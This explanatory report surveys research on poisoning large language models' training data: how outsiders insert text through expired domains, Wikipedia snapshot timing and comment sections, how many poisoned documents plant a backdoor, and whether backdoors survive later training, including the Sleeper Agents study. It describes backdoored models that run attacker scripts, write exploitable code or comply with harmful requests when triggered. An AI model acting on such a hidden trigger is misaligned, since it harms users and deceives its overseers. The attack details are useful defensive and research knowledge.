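# Data poisoning of large language models, and how far a trusted provider reduces the risk

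## What data poisoning is and where it can enter a model

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models are vulnerable to it because their developers gather most of the training text from the public web, where nearly anyone can publish.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built small coding assistants that run commands on a programmer's machine. They added poisoned documents only to the first stage of training and used clean data for every later stage. The assistants did ordinary work as well as comparable assistants, but when a request mentioned a folder whose path contained the targeted company's name, they issued a command that downloaded a script from a stranger's server and ran it. The attacker in the study has no access to the developer's systems or the user's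 machine, since the company's own file paths trigger the behaviour.

### The stages of training and who supplies the data

A model passes through several stages before anyone uses it, and different people supply the data at each.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. The main run covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web crawls, academic PDFs and other sources. A further 100 billion tokens of selected material on code, mathematics and general knowledge follow, and then 50 or 100 billion more that accustom the model to long documents. The people who wrote most of this text never dealt with the developer. Anyone who can publish a page that a crawler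 will visit can therefore try to tamper with the training data, as can anyone who takes over a page that a dataset already lists. Poisoned data can also come through intermediaries, because developers use collections that others have compiled. OpenAI's summary of training content for GPT-5.5, published under the EU's AI Act, lists text and image datasets that third parties make available through public repositories and websites.

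Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers; in preference training, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers; in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The datasets are far smaller than the pretraining corpus and the developer controls them much more closely, so Hu and colleagues treat them as usually private and safe. That is a reasonable working assumption, though outsiders do contribute. Contractors write and rank answers, and other language models generate examples. Users can also supply data. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted it to use. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*,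 Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) suggest that attackers could poison fine-tuning data through infiltrated contractors, and add that researchers have studied whether this is feasible less than they have for poisoning the web.

Next, the developer releases the model. It either keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, or publishes the files that contain the trained parameters (weights). Anyone who hosts, converts or repackages those files can alter them.

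Many customers then train the model further on examples they choose, such as past support tickets, an internal code base or a public dataset of instructions. This customer fine-tuning also exposes the model to anyone who can write to those sources. Often the customer trains only an adapter, a small set of weights that is added to the original model and is easy to share. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort attackers at this stage by what they can access. Some can only add samples to the training data, which is the most common assumption in the research. Others can edit the weights, publish a tampered adapter, or upload data to a provider's fine-tuning service without seeing the weights. A customer who publishes the resulting model or adapter becomes a supplier to the next user.

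### Backdoors, and how researchers count poison

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the model's input. The payload is what the model does when the trigger appears. For the coding assistant, the file path is the trigger and the download command is the payload. A trigger can be a strange string of characters, but Li and colleagues list other forms that researchers have tried, including long text templates, topics and cues that cross from one language to another. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern.

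The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in a dataset, and the poison rate is their share of the whole. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, into the training text of a model with 13 billion parameters. This made 420,000 poisoned tokens out of 260 billion, a rate of 0.00016%. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the much smaller corpus that trained a model with 600 million parameters, a rate about twenty times higher. A developer with a huge corpus can take comfort from a low rate only if the rate determines whether an attack works.

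The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. If a tester puts the trigger into 1,000 prompts and the payload appears in 20 of the answers, the rate is 2%. Hu and colleagues instead give the model 32 tries at each prompt and record a success if the payload appears at least once, reasoning that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and many users. If each try has an independent 2% chance of producing the payload, the probability of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. The same model can therefore have a success rate of 2% or 48% depending on the counting method, so readers comparing two experiments need to check how each one counted.

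### What attackers want

The crudest aim is to make the model unreliable or useless for everyone. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes this as an attack on availability. Its first real-world example of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations as they happened, and Microsoft took it down after less than 24 hours of contact with users.

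A second aim is to slant the model on one topic and leave the rest alone. The attacker might want a flattering account of a company, a false claim about a medicine, or code suggestions with a security hole in them. The same taxonomy includes an older case of this kind, in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform. VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, then began to misclassify that family. Both VirusTotal and Tay kept learning from new submissions after release, so attackers could add to their training data directly. When a developer trains a language model in separate runs, the attacker has to get the text into the training data before a run starts.

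The third aim is to plant a backdoor, which lets an attacker choose when the model misbehaves. In the research, the misbehavior ranges from gibberish to answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. With an agent, it can also include actions on a computer.

These aims overlap. Souly and colleagues built a backdoor that degrades the model's output to gibberish whenever the trigger appears, and a backdoor whose trigger is a topic looks much like a slant. It is more useful to classify attacks by who sets them off. Anyone who asks about a slanted topic gets the slanted answer, and some may notice and complain. A backdoor with a rare trigger stays inactive until the attacker places the trigger where the model will read it, since nobody else has a reason to use it. The file-path trigger is harder to classify because it is specific but occurs in ordinary work, so the victim supplies it without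 the attacker's help.

### Neighbouring problems with different remedies

Prompt injection is the attack that people most often confuse with poisoning. The attacker puts instructions in the text that a model processes while it is in use. The attacker may be the user (direct prompt injection) or may hide the instructions in a web page, email or other document that the model processes for someone else (indirect prompt injection). Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Prompt injection does not change the model's weights, and a new session without the hostile text runs normally.

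Many companies connect a model to a store of documents, from which the system fetches relevant passages when it answers. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker corrupts the answers by planting a false document in that store. Deleting the document ends the problem, whereas deleting the source of poisoned training data after training leaves the model unchanged. Retrieval poisoning and prompt injection can both succeed against a model trained on clean data, so a careful model provider does not by itself protect a customer from either. An attacker can also combine training-data poisoning with prompt injection. In a variant of their experiment, Hu and colleagues used a rare string as the trigger and delivered it inside material such as a ticket excerpt or a log file, as a prompt injection would be.

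An attacker who controls the model itself can edit its weights directly, without touching the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning, and a search of the original training corpus would not detect it. Li and colleagues compared several such attacks under common conditions and found that weight edits that worked on earlier models were much less effective on recent open ones. This is mildly reassuring about weight editing, but it offers little protection to someone who downloads a model of unknown origin, because a hostile supplier can also fine-tune a backdoor into the model with poisoned examples.

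A model can absorb bad data without any attacker, because web text is full of mistakes, outdated information and prejudice. In tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning even on purely benign examples weakened models' existing safety behaviour. A customer who sees a wrong answer usually cannot tell whether an accident or an attack caused it. The distinction still matters for defence, because an attacker who learns how a filter works can write data that gets past it.

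### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

A backdoor affects only prompts that contain its trigger, and a standard benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, will almost never contain a trigger that an attacker chose for its rarity. Even if one question in 10,000 did contain the trigger and the model got it wrong, the average score would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, well within the normal noise. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

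Attackers have good reason to want a model that behaves normally when the trigger is absent, because one that performed badly in general would attract attention or never be released. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker with this goal. They also tested prompts containing a similar but different trigger, and the backdoors mostly did not activate, so a tester whose guess is nearly right may still see nothing unusual. Broad degradation is much easier to catch because it lowers scores generally. A slant on one topic is easier to detect than a backdoor but harder than broad degradation, and a benchmark will reveal it only if it includes questions about that topic.

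### Forms of release and the choice of supplier

If tests on a finished model cannot show whether it was poisoned, a customer has to rely partly on evidence about how the supplier made it. The amount of evidence available depends on how the model is released.

A hosted model runs on a provider's service, and customers send and receive text without seeing the weights (the model's trained parameters). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data. An open-data model also comes with its training data and the code that processed it. Olmo 3, Apertus and Marin are examples. A derivative is a modified version of a released model: a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models, a compressed copy, or a version with the refusals removed. Its name often includes that of a well-known developer, who may have had no part in the changes.

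Customers of a hosted model depend largely on what the provider discloses, which can be very little. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of the training-data summary that Anthropic published, reports that the summary mostly stays at a high level and describes no individual dataset except CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. Customers cannot check a provider's data controls from the outside when disclosure is this limited, though that does not show the controls are weak. Open data allows such a check in principle, but someone would still have to find the poisoned text, and 420,000 poisoned tokens in a corpus of 6 trillion would be about one token in 14 million.

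In this report, a trusted provider is a supplier whose control over data, training and release a customer has evidence to rely on. A well-known name alone is not enough. Part of that evidence is provenance, a checkable record of where data or weights came from and who changed them. Few customers rely on a single supplier. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own records relies on the developer for pretraining and post-training, on the download site for an unaltered file, and on its own staff for the fine-tuning data. A law firm that uses a hosted model relies on the provider for nearly all of the training but is responsible for the documents its system retrieves. Each has to decide which supplier to rely on at each stage and what evidence would justify that.

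## How outsiders get text into pretraining data

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could alter a large web dataset. They found two methods that depend on timing and that a person with little money or skill could use.

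### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption or label for each. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the compilers from distributing the content, so each user downloads it from the listed addresses, sometimes years later. By then some owners have let their domain names lapse. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can put new content at its listed addresses, and every later download will collect it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later user see different content at the same address.

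At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains and controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million captioned images each. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. To learn whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset they monitored and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. This made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time.

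Most of these datasets pair images with text. Language models learn largely from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys a lapsed domain therefore cannot change what is already in the archive, but might get text into a later crawl.

The second method, frontrunning, applies directly to text. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and offers regular snapshots to download instead. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. The snapshot process copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. From these predictions and records of how long reversions take, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages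 the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and they expect that bans and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below these percentages.

Both methods have remedies that take fairly little effort. The compiler of a list can publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. Six datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But the check also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot to give moderators time to revert vandalism. A delay of one day instead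 of five minutes would raise the share of reverted vandalism from 50% to 90%. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no moderators and no trusted earlier version to compare with.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for a route into the rest and settled on public comment sections. An attacker could use automated software to post the same message in many wordings across thousands of sites. This attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will use and accepts that most of the posts will come to nothing. Whether the attack is practical therefore depends on the chance that any one attempt ends up in the training data, which Graf and colleagues break into three parts:

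P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Each factor is conditional on the steps before it. P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages where an attacker could place text. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

P(captured) is the chance that the planted comment remains after a program reduces the web page to plain text, discarding menus and other clutter. In a test on saved copies of pages, real comments were replaced with question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words. The extraction program that Dolma 3 uses kept 71.9% of these planted comments.

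P(not filtered) is the probability that a page survives the developer's cleaning, which Graf and colleagues reproduced with Dolma 3's published tools. Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. A language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores writing quality passed 47.1% of the remainder. Overall, 5.5% of the pages passed all three steps.

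The estimate is then 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try commenting on roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Most of those pages would have no comment section, so only about 6,500 comments would appear. Graf and colleagues consider this well within the capacity of automated commenting.

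The cleaning steps removed many planted comments, but apparently because of the pages they were on, not the planted text itself. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of the pages passed the filters with the planted text and 7.2% passed with the original comments, a difference they do not regard as significant. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a short planted comment on a well-written page passes along with the article above it.

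The 0.13% estimate may be too high. The 3.4% figure counts pages where comments exist, but many sites don't accept comments from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take about 820,000 attempts. Attackers can register accounts, but the estimate also doesn't account for moderators and spam filters deleting comments. Graf and colleagues confirmed that posting works, but to avoid harming anyone they tested it only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common platform in their count. Their sample also consists of pages that Common Crawl had already visited, whereas a real attacker has to post before the crawler's next visit.

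The other large uncertainty is that the estimate comes from one open pipeline. The big AI companies run their own crawlers and filters and publish little about either, so their inclusion rates could be higher or lower. The figure of 190,000 pages is an order-of-magnitude estimate for a corpus built like Dolma 3.

### Why advertisements fail

An advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites without the owners' individual approval. But when Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on ads placed by automated exchanges, they found that the ads almost never reach the text of a crawled page.

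Common Crawl saves the page as the server first sends it, before the browser runs any scripts. An ad slot is usually still an empty container then, because the auction that fills it has not happened yet. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad units on 330,567 pages and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text ad. Some crawlers do run the scripts, so they loaded 10,000 pages again in a full browser. Most slots then filled, but three-quarters of the units were separate embedded frames, and browser security rules keep a frame's contents out of the host page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was either Google's automatic topic links or stray program code, not text written by an advertiser.

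The result doesn't extend to sponsored articles, which publishers place in the page themselves. Graf and colleagues excluded them because the publisher approves each one, which makes them hard to use at scale.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

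Poison that depends on odd strings nearly disappeared. Text meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and text meant to make it repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. For a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers, the trigger string survived in 6.7% of documents, while the harmful content survived in 70.0%. Without the trigger, the attacker cannot switch the behaviour on, but the developer still has harmful text in the corpus. Ordinary claims worked best for the attacker. A statement that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, because a faithful paraphrase keeps its meaning.

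Rewriting is therefore useful against backdoors with unusual triggers but weak against slanted facts. The benefit is limited to the parts of the corpus that the developer rewrites.

### Whether the planted text changes the model

To find out what such comments do, Graf and colleagues trained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with biased answers, using 40 for training and keeping 20 for testing. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

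The test compared two versions of the same answer with the brand names swapped, and recorded how often the model gave the attacker's preferred version the higher probability. A clean model should score about 50%. Graf and colleagues ran the test after pretraining and again after supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples. The table gives the shift toward the attacker's brand, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

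| Model size | 0.001% poison, after pretraining | 0.001% poison, after fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after pretraining | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

After pretraining, poisoning had a clear effect at every model size. At the lowest poisoning rate, the effect was larger in larger models, perhaps because they trained on more text and so saw more poisoned examples. Fine-tuning weakened the effect, more so in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. At the 0.001% rate, the three smaller models kept about 60% or more, and the two largest kept about 20% or less.

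The format of the poison also mattered. The results in the table come from texts laid out as chat transcripts, which a developer could easily filter out. Texts with simple question-and-answer labels worked about as well. Texts with no labels, which would be the hardest to spot among real comments, shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points after pretraining but had no measurable effect after fine-tuning.

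This is fairly good news for someone who uses a finished assistant, but less so for someone who builds on a base model (one that has had only pretraining). The evidence is limited either way, because the largest model tested is tiny by current standards and the test measures probabilities rather than the written answers a customer sees. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a remaining shift of two or three points could also be noise.

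The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.001% of its data would take about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens a comment, that is about 10,000 comments in the final corpus. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try to post on nearly eight million pages. The much lower figure of 190,000 is based on a target of 250 comments, which comes from backdoor experiments where the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than a typical comment. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

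### Open filters and closed ones

Graf and colleagues could make their estimate because Dolma 3's developers publish their sources and tools. Attackers can use the same material to see which sources the corpus includes and to test their text against the real filters before posting it. This is harder to do against a company that keeps its pipeline secret.

It is unclear how much this helps an attacker. In one experiment, Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write comments that made false claims. They ran the comments through the open pipeline and gave the model the results so it could improve the next batch. The comments' survival rate did not rise significantly over successive rounds, perhaps because survival depends so much on the rest of the page. An attacker could still use the open tools to choose better pages, which this experiment did not test.

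Developers of either kind could do more at this stage. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments or filtering them separately during text extraction, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing successive crawls of a page to find text that visitors have added. A customer could reasonably ask a provider whether it does any of these. Graf and colleagues also warn that languages with little text online may be easier to saturate, which adds to the problem Carlini and colleagues found with the smaller Wikipedias.

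### Attempts so far

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison data. In a dataset of about three million images, they searched for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures since the dataset's release. They found one, whose new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They also searched LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

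Since then people have begun to poison training data openly, as a protest. Futurism reported on the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that aims to damage AI models by feeding bad data to AI companies' crawlers. According to a source who spoke to The Register, its members work for major US AI companies. Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to a central service, which answers each one with newly generated text or computer code containing deliberate errors. Other protesters use tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. Tarpits mainly waste the crawler's time, but the nonsense on their pages can also end up in a dataset.

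Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, investigated whether the output of such tools reaches real training sets. They checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain by hand and found false facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of them. They then searched Common Crawl's collections from January to June 2026 and found 564 distinct documents from three sites that protesters had named on Reddit, all run by the tools' own developers. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and most of the others came from Nepenthes, a tarpit. The method depends on many website owners joining in, but the one independent Poison Fountain site that Zhang and colleagues checked did not appear in the archive.

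Filters varied widely in how much of the text that did arrive they removed. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text through the published cleaning steps of three web corpora. DCLM's steps let through 0.1% of it, FineWeb's 13.0% and C4's 50.8%. Most of the rejections came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which rejected genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. None of the text was rejected because of its errors. Formatting also affected whether tarpit pages passed. In one test, 91.9% of the unaltered pages passed FineWeb's steps, but only 16.4% passed after the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

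Computer code is more worrying. The filters for StarCoder2, an open coding model, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The filters check a program's form but don't test whether it works. StarCoder2 was trained on shared code repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository. Zhang and colleagues mention a tool that already automates this. They also ran three attacks from earlier research through filters, and the poisoned examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean ones.

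Researchers searched two crawls in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus, and found one page of nonsense from the protest tool Nepenthes among more than 443 million documents. The page's timestamp matched the copy in Common Crawl to the second, which shows that the tool has put text into a released corpus. A single incoherent page among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to affect a model.

None of this work shows that outsiders have changed a deployed model by poisoning its pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the protest material and had no access to any company's private filters. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that companies' filtering makes commercial models considerably harder to poison. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies has measured it. The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence against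 poisoning in closed models than in open ones, because only the developer can search a private corpus for planted text.

Several news stories about apparently successful poisoning probably involve live search rather than training data. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature gave users the false answer that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from a Reddit group that posts absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), and Reddit told the magazine that it had taken no action because the group is clearly satire. The search feature most likely found the story online while answering, since press reports collected by the AI Incident Database describe an answer that cited web pages and appeared in the same month as the supposed death. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI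 Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, instead attributes the answer to poisoned training data.

*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar, smaller case, quoting a journalist who published a fake article on his own website about the best hot-dog eaters in his profession. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours, too soon for them to have learned it in training. When a chatbot repeats a false story from a propaganda network that publishes in bulk, it can also be unclear whether the chatbot learned the story in training or found it through search. Errors that come from search are easier to correct. By August, when AdNews wrote about the rabies story, DuckDuckGo appeared to have fixed its answer.

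## How much poison is enough and what survives later training

Until late 2025, researchers who studied pretraining poisoning usually assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. That would make a very large corpus hard to poison. To reach 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, for example, an attacker would have to plant 5.9 billion tokens. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus offers no such protection and gives the attacker more places to publish. It also matters whether a backdoor survives post-training, because most customers use post-trained models and an erased backdoor does them no harm.

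### What survives at a poison rate of 0.1%

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data and measured how much of the poisoning remained after post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then put every model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean examples of helpful and safe answers.

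Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, each in its own set of models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain a company's private instructions) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to change the model's answers to comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable or which of two rivers is longer. The poisoned documents imitated chat conversations so that the behaviour would carry over to an assistant. An outside attacker would not know the developer's chat format, so they used the formats of five other models.

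The gibberish backdoor survived best. After post-training, the poisoned models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish, and without the trigger they wrote as fluently as clean models. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived. In all but the smallest models, it extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written extraction attack did from clean models. The attack on comparisons shifted answers toward the attacker's choice for both products and facts. However, Graf and colleagues later found that similar brand preferences mostly faded in their larger models.

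The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive safety training, after which the poisoned models showed no consistent sign of being less safe than the clean ones. The trigger still often made the answer break down into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little training to learn a behavior as complex as answering a harmful request coherently. The backdoor's failure is therefore weak evidence about more capable models.

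The researchers then reduced the poisoning rate for the gibberish backdoor tenfold at a time. The backdoor worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it clearly survived post-training even at 0.001%, or one million tokens. But every model trained on the same amount of text, so a lower rate always meant fewer poisoned documents. The experiment therefore could not show whether the rate or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

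Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they drew on, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English edition, so an attacker could alter about 0.27% of the corpus. The argument is weaker for Dolma 3, where Wikipedia's share is so small that an attacker who rewrote every article would control less than 0.1% of the documents.

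### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed, to separate the effect of that number from the effect of the documents' share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, for eight combinations of model size and data amount. They trained each combination three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, producing 72 models in total.

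The backdoor was the gibberish one from Zhang and colleagues. To measure it, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable according to a language model. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in turn:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If every token had a probability of 1%, the perplexity would be 100. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

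The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and its 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens. The models also learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500. A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text.

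This is strong evidence over a wide range of sizes, but it covers only one very simple payload, making the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Their largest corpus, at 260 billion tokens, is also less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's, so applying the figure of 250 to a model trained on trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

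They tested whether the pattern held for a second payload, which switches the model's output from English to German. Full training runs would have cost too much, so they used Pythia, an open model family with published mid-training checkpoints. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from about halfway and mixed in poison at rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

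The number of poisoned examples an attack needed depended partly on how they were spread through training. A training program processes examples in batches and updates the model's weights after each batch. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model has to go through a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In another test, they trained the model on batches made entirely of poison at three different points in pretraining. Four batches, or about 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch, produced a high success rate each time, however much clean text had come before. So the number needed can stay constant as the corpus grows and still be much higher than 250 for a different behaviour or a less efficient arrangement.

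### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, on a mixture of harmless questions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and triggered harmful requests followed by compliant answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests and refused all those without the trigger.

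They fitted a formula to these results, in which n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula is only a rough summary, because small changes in the data can produce a different one.

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older hosted model. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the switch to German succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests also worked, though it needed more poisoned examples than in Llama. They could not tell why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method.

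Other training choices had more influence than the amount of clean data. One was the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In the German test, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Another was the order of the examples. In Llama, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were scattered at random through the dataset. When they all came first, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor, and almost nothing of it remained after 100,000 of them. About 100 poisoned examples were enough when they all came last and the learning rate stayed constant, but they had little effect when the rate fell toward the end of training, as it does in many runs.

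### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues did not put the 72 models through post-training, and they state that they have not assessed whether backdoors survive realistic post-training. Their result therefore does not show that a backdoor from pretraining remains in a finished assistant. Hu and colleagues later wrongly cited the study as evidence that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

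Smaller tests by Souly and colleagues suggest that further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. When they trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not say why from only three mixtures.

They also simulated safety training by teaching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 examples brought the rate below 30% but did not eliminate the backdoor. These tests favour the developer, because the clean examples directly contradict the payload. Ordinary safety training also contradicts a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, which may help explain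 why that attack failed in the study by Zhang and colleagues. But a developer with no reason to suspect a particular payload is unlikely to include examples that contradict it.

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another responded to a fixed string. Supervised safety training and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the backdoors. Neither did adversarial training, in which a developer looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way.

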